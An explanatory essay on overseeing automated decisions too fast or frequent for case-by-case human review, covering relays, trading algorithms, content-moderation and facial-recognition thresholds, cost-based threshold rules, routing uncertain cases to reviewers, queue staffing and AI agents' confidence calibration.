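# Oversight of automated decisions made too fast or too often for case-by-case review

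## Why some automated decisions cannot be reviewed one at a time

Many automated systems act on their own output without waiting for a person to approve it. A protection relay, a device that monitors a power line, signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects an electrical fault. A trading algorithm sends, changes and cancels orders on a stock exchange. A moderation classifier, the software that social platforms use to find posts that break their rules, takes some posts down and leaves the rest up. People own these systems and are responsible for the results. The obvious way to supervise them would be per-decision review, in which a person examines a decision and can change it before it takes effect. A loan officer does this when checking a computer's recommendation before the bank writes to the applicant.

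People can individually review only a small share of the decisions made by relays, trading algorithms and moderation classifiers. The owners of these systems rely mostly on system-level oversight, in which people supervise a system's rules, limits, overall results and records without examining each decision. The same problem now applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out chains of actions by themselves. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that having a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

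### Too fast, too often, or both

Speed and volume both defeat per-decision review, but they do it differently, and a remedy for one can be useless against the other.

Some automated decisions happen too fast for a person to review. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write and test software, the time available for a decision must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. Where it does not, the paper places the action within limits that people set beforehand instead of in an approval queue. A protection relay, for example, has to respond within tens of milliseconds, before the fault current damages equipment or disturbs the rest of the grid, and a person needs longer than that to notice a warning light.

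Relays seldom act, though. WECC oversees the reliability of the power grid that runs from western Canada into Mexico. Its *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) lists 1,223 protection-system operations across that grid for the last quarter of 2025, or about 13 a day.

A moderation classifier on a large platform makes too many decisions for people to review each one, even though any single post could wait an hour for a moderator. Some small forums do hold every post until somebody approves it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) is about software agents, but its analysis applies equally here. It compares the rate at which a system generates decisions that need approval (G) with the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them (H). While G stays at or below H, review is substantive. As G passes H, each decision gets less attention. When G is far larger than H, people keep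 approving decisions, but they rely on proxy signals and no longer understand what they approve.

Trading algorithms act both too fast and too often for case-by-case review. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021) used exchange message records to study latency arbitrage, in which several firms race to trade on a price that has just gone out of date, or to withdraw it. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. There was about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, or about 51,000 races across the index in an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. Races are only part of trading activity. The US database of orders and trades recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, according to figures in a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

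Reviewing decisions afterwards removes the deadline, and with it the obstacle of speed, but it doesn't reduce the number of decisions to review. Thirteen relay operations a day are few enough for engineers to examine every one, and the rules require it. *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, a standard that WECC publishes in its British Columbia version, applies when an owner's protection system opens its breaker. The owner must establish within 120 days whether the system misoperated, meaning that it acted without need, acted too slowly or failed to act. Once the owner finds a cause, it has 60 days to draw up a corrective plan or explain why it will not.

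In one region of the United States, a committee of engineers then checks the owners' findings every quarter. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) reports 133 misoperations in the region in 2024, down from 277 in 2016. The quarterly reviews may well have helped, as ReliabilityFirst's staff believe, but owners were also replacing old equipment over those years, and the report has no comparison region to separate the two effects. Even complete review leaves some misoperations unexplained. About 17% were categorized as "unknown" or "other", and ReliabilityFirst warns that the unexplained ones are likely to recur because nobody found the underlying problem.

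People cannot review every decision made by a classifier that handles millions of posts a day. Postponing the reviews doesn't help, because each day's unreviewed decisions are added to the next day's.

### The arithmetic of volume

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each. Reviewing them all would take about 167,000 hours a day, or about 21,000 eight-hour shifts. To cover all seven days with reviewers who each work five, the platform would need around 29,000 reviewers, before allowing for holidays, illness or second opinions.

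The estimate of 21,000 shifts assumes that each post takes one minute to review. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes moderators who must judge flagged material within seconds. At ten seconds a post, the estimate falls to about 3,500 shifts, which a very large company could conceivably staff. But review at that speed is mostly quick recognition. Ten seconds is enough to recognise a picture of a person driving, but probably not enough to judge whether the picture shows an offence, a contrast the paper itself draws.

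Real volumes are of the same order. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects the notices that online platforms must file under the Digital Services Act when they restrict content. In early September 2026 it held about 3.8 billion of them from the previous 180 days, or 21 million a day across 367 platforms. The platforms classed 43% of these decisions as fully automated. That leaves some 12 million a day in which automation did not do everything, so people clearly do touch a great many cases, though the label gives no hint of how long anyone looked. The count also understates the task in one respect, because it covers only restrictions. A classifier that leaves a post alone has made a decision too, and those never enter the database. (In another respect the figure is too broad for a comparison with social media posts, since it includes product listings in online shops.)

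A platform could try to keep up by giving each reviewer more cases. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call the result oversight saturation. Reviewers begin to trust the machine's output too readily, repeated requests wear down their attention, and in time they can lose the skill to judge the cases. This can go on for a long time before any visible failure. The report recommends capping each reviewer's load and, when the load exceeds the cap, adding reviewers, slowing the system down or pausing its less important work. That advice is at least coherent for moderation, but a relay that waited for a reviewer would no longer protect anything. Trading falls between the two because competitors, not physics, set the deadline, and an exchange could in principle lengthen it for everyone.

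### The arithmetic of speed

With fast systems, what matters most is how much goes wrong before anyone can intervene. Exposure is the number of bad decisions made between the start of a fault and the moment the system stops:

exposure = decisions per second × share wrong × (seconds to detect + seconds to stop)

Suppose a trading firm installs a faulty update in a program that sends 200 orders a second, and the fault spoils 5% of them. Staff take four minutes to notice and another minute to shut the program down. In those 300 seconds, the program sends 200 × 0.05 × 300, or 3,000 bad orders. A button that stops the program in one second would reduce the total only to 2,410, because staff would still take four minutes to notice the fault. An automatic check that detects the fault in two seconds and stops the program in one more would reduce it to 30.

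Reviewing the orders one at a time would have achieved almost nothing here. A person reading one order a minute would have seen five of the 60,000 orders sent in those five minutes, and there was roughly a 23% chance that at least one of those five was bad.

The terms in the formula also depend on each other. A fault that spoils only 0.1% of orders is much harder to see, so it may run for longer. If it runs for five hours before the program stops, it produces 3,600 bad orders, more than the conspicuous fault did.

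Exposure counts decisions but doesn't measure the harm each one can do. ReliabilityFirst describes a protection system that failed to disconnect a large generator during a fault in 2024 because staff had left an error behind in earlier work on the equipment. The exposure was only one decision, but the failure could have damaged the generator.

### Errors at scale

A classifier gives each post a score, which people often read as the probability that the post breaks the rules. The system acts automatically on posts that score above a level called the threshold. A false positive is a case where the system acted but should not have, and a false negative, or miss, is a case where it failed to act when it should have.

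Suppose that 0.5% of posts on the platform with 10 million posts a day break the rules. This share is the base rate, which platforms call prevalence. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of the violating posts, a figure known as recall, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The platform removes every post the classifier flags.

| | Breaks the rules | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 45,000 | 49,750 | 94,750 |
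| Left up | 5,000 | 9,900,250 | 9,905,250 |
| Total | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier handles 9,945,250 posts correctly, so its overall accuracy is about 99.45%. But only 45,000 of its 94,750 removals are correct, so its precision, the share of actions that were right, is about 47%.

Innocent posts outnumber violating ones by 199 to 1, so a tiny error rate among the innocent produces as many removals as a high success rate among the guilty. In symbols, with base rate b, recall r and a wrongful-flag rate f among innocent posts:

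precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If the base rate rises to 5% and the classifier is unchanged, precision increases to about 90%. Precision therefore depends on both the classifier and the posts it screens, so a platform cannot assume that a figure measured on one kind of content holds for another.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because a classifier that never removed anything would score 99.5%, slightly better than the one in the table. The error rate also depends on the denominator. The 49,750 wrongful removals are 0.5% of innocent posts but 53% of all removals, and a company can truthfully publish either figure.

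The operating point is the pair of error rates that a given threshold produces, here 0.5% wrongful flags and 10% misses. With a higher threshold, the system flags fewer innocent posts but misses more violating ones.

Reviewing only the 94,750 flagged posts in the table, at a minute each, would take about 1,600 hours, or just under 200 shifts, compared with 21,000 shifts for reviewing every post. But those reviewers would never see the 5,000 misses, which make up about one in 2,000 of the posts left up. Misses are easier to detect on a power grid, because a fault that a relay fails to clear stays on the line until protection further away cuts it off, and WECC could list six failed or slow trips in its quarter. A missed post triggers no such backup, so the platform may never learn of it unless a user reports it.

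### Where people can still act

People can still choose the threshold and set the limits before the system runs. While it runs, they can watch the overall numbers, take over selected cases and stop the system. Afterwards, they can audit a sample, hear complaints and work out from the records what happened.

EDPS regards oversight during operation as the most consequential, because a person can then still intervene before the output takes effect. That holds for a welfare claim. It presupposes a stretch of time that relays and trading algorithms do not leave, and EDPS itself quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that no operator can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly. The operator, she wrote, can monitor its decisions only "at some meta level". (Some laws demand a person in the individual decision regardless.)

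Platforms can reverse large numbers of decisions after making them. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. At the 2026 pace, platforms would impose some 15 billion restrictions in two years, so the reversals amount to very roughly one in 300. This ratio is not the error rate, since many people never contest a removal.

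*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight by what the overseer watches and changes. In real-time oversight, a person monitors the system as it works and can halt, modify or override a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look at aggregate data, often over days or weeks, and then recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system to prevent future harm. The framework also includes a compliance layer, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails built in before deployment.

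Their division is similar to the one between per-decision review and system-level oversight, but the two classify halts differently. A risk manager who shuts down a trading program acts in real time, but the shutdown is system-level oversight because the manager has not examined any individual orders.

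## Setting the rules and thresholds in advance

The people who run a classifier make their most consequential choice when they set the threshold, before it processes any posts. On the platform with 10 million posts a day, moving the threshold can add or prevent tens of thousands of removals a day without anyone having to look at the posts.

### The trade-off curve

An engineer can see how wrongful removals trade off against misses by trying every threshold on a set of posts that experts have labelled, and plotting recall against the share of innocent posts flagged. The points form a curve, usually called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and each point is called an operating point. Changing the threshold only moves the platform along the curve, so it needs a better classifier to make fewer errors of both kinds.

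Here are three thresholds for the same platform, where 50,000 posts a day break the rules. The middle row shows the threshold from the earlier example.

| Threshold | Recall | Innocent posts flagged | Wrongful removals | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 2% | 199,000 | 2,000 | 19% |
| 0.09 | 90% | 0.5% | 49,750 | 5,000 | 47% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.1% | 9,950 | 12,500 | 79% |

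Raising the threshold from 0.09 to 0.50 prevents 39,800 wrongful removals a day but leaves another 7,500 violating posts up. Lowering it from 0.09 to 0.01 catches 3,000 more violations, with about 50 additional wrongful removals for each.

### The cost rule

The curve doesn't tell the platform which point to choose. For that, someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Call the cost of a wrongful removal C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN, and suppose that a post breaks the rules with probability p. Removing it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so removal costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Leaving it up costs p × C_FN on average. Removal is the cheaper choice when

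(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful removal. If they are equally bad, the platform should remove posts that score above 0.50. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 0.09.

The totals in the table are consistent with this. If a wrongful removal and a miss each count as one unit of harm, a day's errors total 22,450 units at a threshold of 0.50 and 54,750 at 0.09, so the higher threshold is better. If a miss counts as ten units, the totals are 134,950 at 0.50 and 99,750 at 0.09, so the lower threshold is better. A platform that gives misses this greater weight is therefore right, by its own values, to choose 0.09, even though it will make five times as many wrongful removals as it would at 0.50.

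The rule can also be applied in reverse. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, so a company that picks 0.80 because it looked sensible on a chart has implicitly accepted that ratio, whether or not anyone discussed it.

### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation treats the score as a true probability, so it requires the score to be calibrated. In a calibrated score, half of all posts that score 0.5 break the rules. If only a fifth of them do, a platform that sets its threshold at 0.5 to treat the two errors as equally bad is, for posts with that score, treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. Many scores don't even look like probabilities. Facial recognition software, for example, scores the similarity of two faces, and assessors tested one company's algorithm at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, according to Biometric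 Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. With such a score, the owner cannot calculate the threshold from the cost rule and has to measure the error rates at each setting.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. If the base rate moves from b to b′ while violating and innocent posts otherwise look the same as before, the true odds that a post breaks the rules change by this factor:

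[b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

If violations fall from 0.5% of posts to 0.1%, a post that scores 0.50 now has only about a 17% chance of breaking the rules. A platform that considers wrongful removals and missed violations equally bad should leave it up. When there is very little to find, even an accurate system may achieve almost nothing. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes police cameras that scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations and produced one false match and no direct arrests.

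Harms are harder still to weigh, because they fall on different people. British police search the Police National Database by comparing a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the proportion of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the council reversed its order a month later.

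The drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of the lost leads were any good, since a possible match may be the wrong person. The forces felt the loss of leads directly, while a false match harms whoever is in the photograph. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, replies that trained officers review every result. That review reduces the harm from a false match but doesn't eliminate it.

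A common threshold can also produce unequal error rates between groups, most obviously when the scores are less accurate for some groups than for others. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that tests of the database system found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects.

A classifier can also wrongly flag one group's posts more often than another's when its scores are equally good for both. Suppose a moderation classifier has the same recall (75%) and precision (79%) for two groups of users, and that 0.5% of posts from the first group and 1% from the second break the rules. Rearranging the precision formula shows that it flags 0.1% of the posts that follow the rules in the first group and 0.2% in the second, so innocent users in the second group lose posts twice as often. The platform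 could equalise those rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but then recall or precision would differ.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

Police in London and elsewhere use live facial recognition. Cameras scan passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist. The software alerts an officer to any match above the threshold, and the officer decides whether to stop the person. The threshold therefore determines which faces an officer considers.

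In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested the software that London's Metropolitan Police use. His team at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, sent test subjects through the crowd at five police deployments in 2022. The team then replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 images at several thresholds, and calculated each rate from about 4,000 passes in front of the cameras.

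| Threshold | Subjects on the watchlist recognised | False matches | False matches expected with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | none | below 0.004% |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 of the test subjects. Twenty-two of them were Black, although Black subjects made 29% of the passes. At 0.60 there were too few false matches to establish a difference between groups, and at 0.64 there were none. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above.

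The Metropolitan Police used a higher threshold. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists more than 200 deployments between January and early September, all with a minimum threshold of 0.64. The force confirmed 13 false alerts in that time. On 23 April, cameras near Tottenham Court Road scanned an estimated 55,970 faces and produced 14 alerts, none of which the force recorded as false.

NPL's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off behind that choice. On a day when 20,000 people pass the cameras, ten of them on a watchlist of 10,000 images, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 prevents about 2.8 false alerts but also 0.6 correct ones. This is worthwhile if missing a wanted person is less than about five times as bad as a false alert. Someone who thinks mainly of violent offenders might put the ratio much higher, and someone stopped by mistake might put it lower.

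False alerts have been rarer in practice than the tests suggest. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, though it gives the threshold as 0.6. Misses are much harder to count because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

Eight of the ten false alerts in the force's annual report involved Black people, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was half, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If it was 40%, that would happen about 1% of the time.

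Groups can also differ in how often the system correctly matches them. Essex Police (2026) reported on two studies of its own live system. Neither found excessive false identifications, but both found that the algorithm recognised some groups on the watchlist better than others, and Black men best of all. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force had paused its cameras after learning of such a disparity. These differences can also depend on the threshold. In one of the two studies, NPL used thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, and Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant group differences at the upper two.

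### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved its thresholds in the same direction on a far larger scale. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters removed content. He called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

Meta made several other changes at the same time, so no later figure isolates the effect of the thresholds. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on users to report a post before it acted. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave some classifiers additional signals, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

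Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. It halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. This is partly because, as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. At the same precision, wrongful removals in that category would have fallen by 54%.

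Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The December 2024 estimate implied 80% to 90%, so removals have probably become more accurate, but by less than the fall in mistakes suggests.

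The effect on misses is less clear. The prevalence of most kinds of violating content stayed about the same. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed part of that rise, and a further one in the second quarter, to its effort to reduce mistakes. The figure was 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter, but Meta had by then retrained the reviewers who label the samples, so the later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to real-world events.

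Outside researchers found a steeper deterioration in Facebook comments addressed to members of the US House of Representatives. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used language models to classify comments to 100 members in the six months before and after the change. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, abusive comments tripled. But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, after Meta began recommending more political content. The reported categories of abuse together rose from roughly 1.1% of comments to 1.4%. Threats of violence grew faster, from about 0.08% to 0.14%. The models were right about 79% of the time, a wide margin of error for something this rare. Ynetnews reports that Meta disputes the conclusions.

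### Who may move a threshold

If one edit can double the number of removals, the owner needs to control who makes it and what must happen beforehand. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) sets out what ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, expects of trading firms. The briefing is not binding, but it explains rules that are. Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. They must also timestamp, approve and record each such change. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as new thresholds, a replaced data feed or the retraining of a machine learning component.

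ESMA also expects traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set the limits on orders together. A trader who finds a limit inconvenient cannot loosen it alone. Firms should count how often each limit triggers and use those counts when they review the limit.

ESMA warns that a series of minor recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose staff at the example platform lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.09 in 41 steps of 0.01. The average step adds fewer than 1,000 wrongful removals a day, which might look too small to justify a new test, but together the steps raise wrongful removals from 9,950 to 49,750 a day. The platform can catch this by comparing each new setting with the last one it tested instead of with the previous day's.

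Error rates can also jump without anyone deliberately changing the system. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled false positives.

Publishing the threshold lets outsiders check it against test results. The Metropolitan Police publish theirs for every live deployment, but the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the database search was using. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces plans to require independent bias testing and for a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, but neither is law yet.

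### How much a threshold controls

Whoever sets the threshold may control the outcomes. The police chiefs ordered one change of setting, which cut the number of searches that produced a lead by three quarters.

Other choices matter as much as the threshold, though. When Mansfield kept the threshold at 0.60 and relaxed the settings that determine which faces the software processes, recognition rose from 85% to 89% and false matches from 0.25% to 0.30%. A longer watchlist raises false matches roughly in proportion. Conditions on the day also affect recognition. With the relaxed settings, the software recognised 83% of subjects on a crowded Saturday in Oxford Street and 94% in Cardiff.

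The more serious objection is that no threshold can account for context that the score leaves out. A bystander may post a video of a killing as evidence of a crime, and someone else may post it to celebrate the killing. If both posts score 0.70, any threshold will treat them alike. The platform can train a classifier that also uses the caption, write an exception into its rules, or set a second, lower threshold above which posts go to a human reviewer.

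The objection is right about individual posts, but whoever chose the threshold is still responsible for the totals. Someone who sets the example platform's threshold at 0.50 can know that about 10,000 innocent posts will come down tomorrow, though not which ones. Whether the law would treat each removal as that person's decision is a separate question.

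## Sending uncertain or high-impact cases to people

A platform can set two thresholds instead of one. The classifier acts alone on posts that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and people decide what to do with the posts in between. This arrangement is called routing, and the range between the thresholds is called the review band.

The classifier scores the post. The system removes the post if the score is above the band and leaves it up if the score is below. If the score is inside the band, the post joins a queue, and the platform has to choose whether to hide it in the meantime. A reviewer reads the post with its caption and context and decides. The platform stores the decision as a labelled example, which its engineers can use to recalibrate the scores, retrain the classifier or move the thresholds.

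Routing only works where a case can wait, so it suits moderation but not protection relays.

### Chow's rule

The cost rule for a single threshold weighs a wrongful removal against a miss. Routing adds a third option, review, which has its own cost in staff time and delay. Chow's rule is to refer a case when the expected cost of an automatic error exceeds the cost of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, trace it to the engineer C. K. Chow. If a review costs C_R, the platform should refer a post when

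min[(1 − p) × C_FP, p × C_FN] > C_R

The left side is the expected cost of the better automatic decision. The band therefore runs from C_R / C_FN to 1 − C_R / C_FP.

If the platform with 10 million posts a day treats a miss as ten times as bad as a wrongful removal, and a review as a tenth as bad, the band runs from 0.01 to 0.90. If, at a threshold of 0.90, the classifier also catches half of all violations and flags 0.01% of innocent posts, about 221,000 posts a day fall inside the band. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 460 eight-hour shifts. The table compares this approach with the best single threshold, with figures rounded to the nearest hundred and losses in units of one wrongful removal.

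| | Threshold of 0.09, no review | Band, perfect reviewers | Band, reviewers wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 49,800 | 1,000 | 20,800 |
| Misses | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,300 |
| Cost of errors | 99,800 | 21,000 | 63,800 |
| Cost of review | 0 | 22,100 | 22,100 |
| Total cost | 99,800 | 43,100 | 85,900 |

Perfect reviewers cut the total cost by more than half, but reviewers who err one time in ten achieve only a quarter of that reduction. Most posts in the review band break no rules, so even a modest error rate produces many wrongful removals. The platform should therefore add the expected cost of reviewers' mistakes to the cost of review, which narrows the band to roughly 0.02 to 0.42. It should automatically remove a post that scores 0.60, because a reviewer might make the very costly mistake of leaving it up.

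### Risk and coverage

Selective classification is the study of systems that may decline to decide. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides alone, and selective risk is the share of those cases that it gets wrong. An engineer can sort labelled cases by the system's confidence, remove the least confident ones step by step, and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage to get a risk-coverage curve.

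Suppose a system gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, and people take over the 300 about which it is least confident. If those 300 contain 120 of the errors, 80 remain among the other 700, and the error rate on the cases left to the system falls from 20% to about 11%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the 300 contain only about 60 errors and the rate stays at 20%. The curve of error rate against the share of cases sent to people is then flat, and choosing cases by confidence works no better than choosing them at random.

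Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, measured how useful such confidence is in practice. They gave 16 AI agent systems 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, give a verdict and state its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half of the audits to choose a confidence threshold for each system, below which an audit would go to a clinician, then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half. To qualify, the agent and clinician together had to get at least 76% of verdicts right, with a statistical margin for error.

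GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5% in the first half of the audits, but GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its audits to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better. Across all 16 systems, how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones was practically unrelated to accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and it could meet the requirement only if every audit was reviewed.

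Comparisons at a single target are noisy because a system with few distinct confidence values may overshoot it. Chatrath and colleagues report one pair in which the system with the better ranking needed nearly twice as much review for this reason. Sonnet 5's advantage holds despite this problem, because its estimated reliability was also higher, at 85.6% against 82.8%. The absence of clinicians from the study is a more serious limitation. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time on any cases they received, but the cases that confuse an agent may well be hard for clinicians too.

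### Matching cases to reviewers

Chow's rule in its basic form treats reviewers as interchangeable, whereas learning to defer also models each reviewer's strengths. For each case, the system estimates how likely it and each available reviewer are to be right. It refers the case only if some reviewer's advantage is large enough to justify the review.

Suppose a classifier is 70% likely to be right about a post in Tagalog slang. A Tagalog speaker might be 95% likely to be right, but a reviewer who reads only English might be 60% likely, so sending the post to that reviewer would make an error more likely. A rule based only on the classifier's confidence could do this, because it would send the post to whichever reviewer was free.

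*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a test of this idea on small photographs labelled by people. The researchers grouped the labels into three simulated experts, each knowledgeable about only some kinds of object. A simple comparison rule sent every photograph on which the classifier's confidence was below 0.5 to an expert picked at random. The learned rule chose more suitable experts, who were right substantially more often. Moderators' strengths are less clearly divided than those of the simulated experts. A platform would need enough checked decisions from each reviewer to estimate their strengths, and would have to update the estimates as people joined, left or improved.

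### Ranking by impact

A score measures how likely a post is to break the rules, but doesn't measure how much harm it would do. A platform can rank the posts awaiting review by expected harm instead:

expected harm = probability × severity × expected reach

Here, severity is the harm per view if the post breaks the rules, and reach is the number of further views it gets before somebody acts.

| Post | Probability | Severity | Further views | Expected harm |
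|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a fake discount | 0.80 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Possible call to attack a shelter at a named address | 0.05 | 1,000 | 500 | 25,000 |

Ranking by expected harm puts the possible threat ahead of the fake discount, which would come first in a queue sorted by score. The possible threat's expected harm is more than 15 times greater, even though the post is probably innocent and fewer people will see it. The ranking has to change as posts spread. If the fake discount went viral and was expected to get 100,000 more views, its expected harm would be 80,000 and it would move to the top.

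The severity figures are the weakest part of the formula. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 0–10 scale for harmful actions by the company's coding agent. An easily reversed change to local files rates 0, deleting rows from a live database rates 7, and leaking a company's entire source code rates 10. The scale ranks harms, but the leak may be far more than 10/7 times as bad as the deleted rows. Multiplying by severity requires figures that show how many times worse one harm is than another, so someone has to decide, for example, how many fake discounts are as bad as one call to violence.

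Expected harm also doesn't measure how much a review would achieve. If the system removes a dangerous post and is almost certainly right, a reviewer can add little. Reviews are most valuable in serious cases where the automatic decision might well be wrong.

### Queues and staffing

Waiting times rise more and more steeply as the workload approaches what reviewers can handle. Suppose one reviewer takes a minute per post on average and so can handle 60 an hour. In the standard model of a queue, where arrivals and review times are random, the average number of hours from a post's arrival to the decision is 1 / (60 − arrivals per hour).

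| Arrivals per hour | Share of capacity | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes |

Raising arrivals from 57 to 59 posts an hour triples the average time a post takes to get through review, because a reviewer near capacity has almost no idle time to catch up after a burst. A large team that shares one queue can run closer to its limit before delays become serious, but no team can keep up once arrivals exceed capacity. If the example platform staffed 400 shifts instead of 460, its reviewers would fall behind by 29,000 posts a day, and after a week the backlog would be more than a full day's work.

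Telling reviewers to hurry would probably raise their error rate, and the earlier table shows how quickly that eliminates the benefit of review. The platform can instead narrow the band of posts it sends to reviewers. Under Chow's rule, it can do this without arbitrary cutoffs by raising the penalty assigned to each review until the staff can handle the queue. If that penalty doubles to a fifth of the penalty for a wrongful removal, the band shrinks from 0.01–0.90 to 0.02–0.80. The posts that drop out are those in the original band with the lowest expected penalty from an automatic decision.

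Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how to adjust the price continuously for a language model that can pass questions to experts. Their rule refers a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the expert plus the extra delay that the question will cause for others. The extra delay depends on the backlog. If the experts finish at most one question at a time, with a fixed chance μ of finishing it in each period, then the total waiting cost of clearing b questions is

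holding cost × b(b + 1) / (2μ)

Ten waiting questions cost 55/μ times the holding cost, and twenty cost 210/μ times, nearly four times as much. The rule therefore refers fewer questions as the queue grows. In a simulation with medical exam questions, taking the queue into account was essential for keeping costs down when the experts fell behind, but it gave no advantage when they kept up.

### Confident errors

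The main failure of routing is that confident errors never reach a reviewer. On the example platform, these errors are the about 1,000 innocent posts that score above 0.90 and the 2,000 violating posts that score below 0.01. Hiring more reviewers for the same band of scores would not catch any of them.

The clinical audits suggest how common such errors can be. On the half of cases each system was most confident about, the 16 systems were right 74.5% to 83.7% of the time, so even the best was wrong on about one in six. Sonnet 5's test results imply about 54 errors in 375 audits. The assumed reviewers made 11 of these, and the other 43, about four in five, were in audits the agent was confident enough to complete alone.

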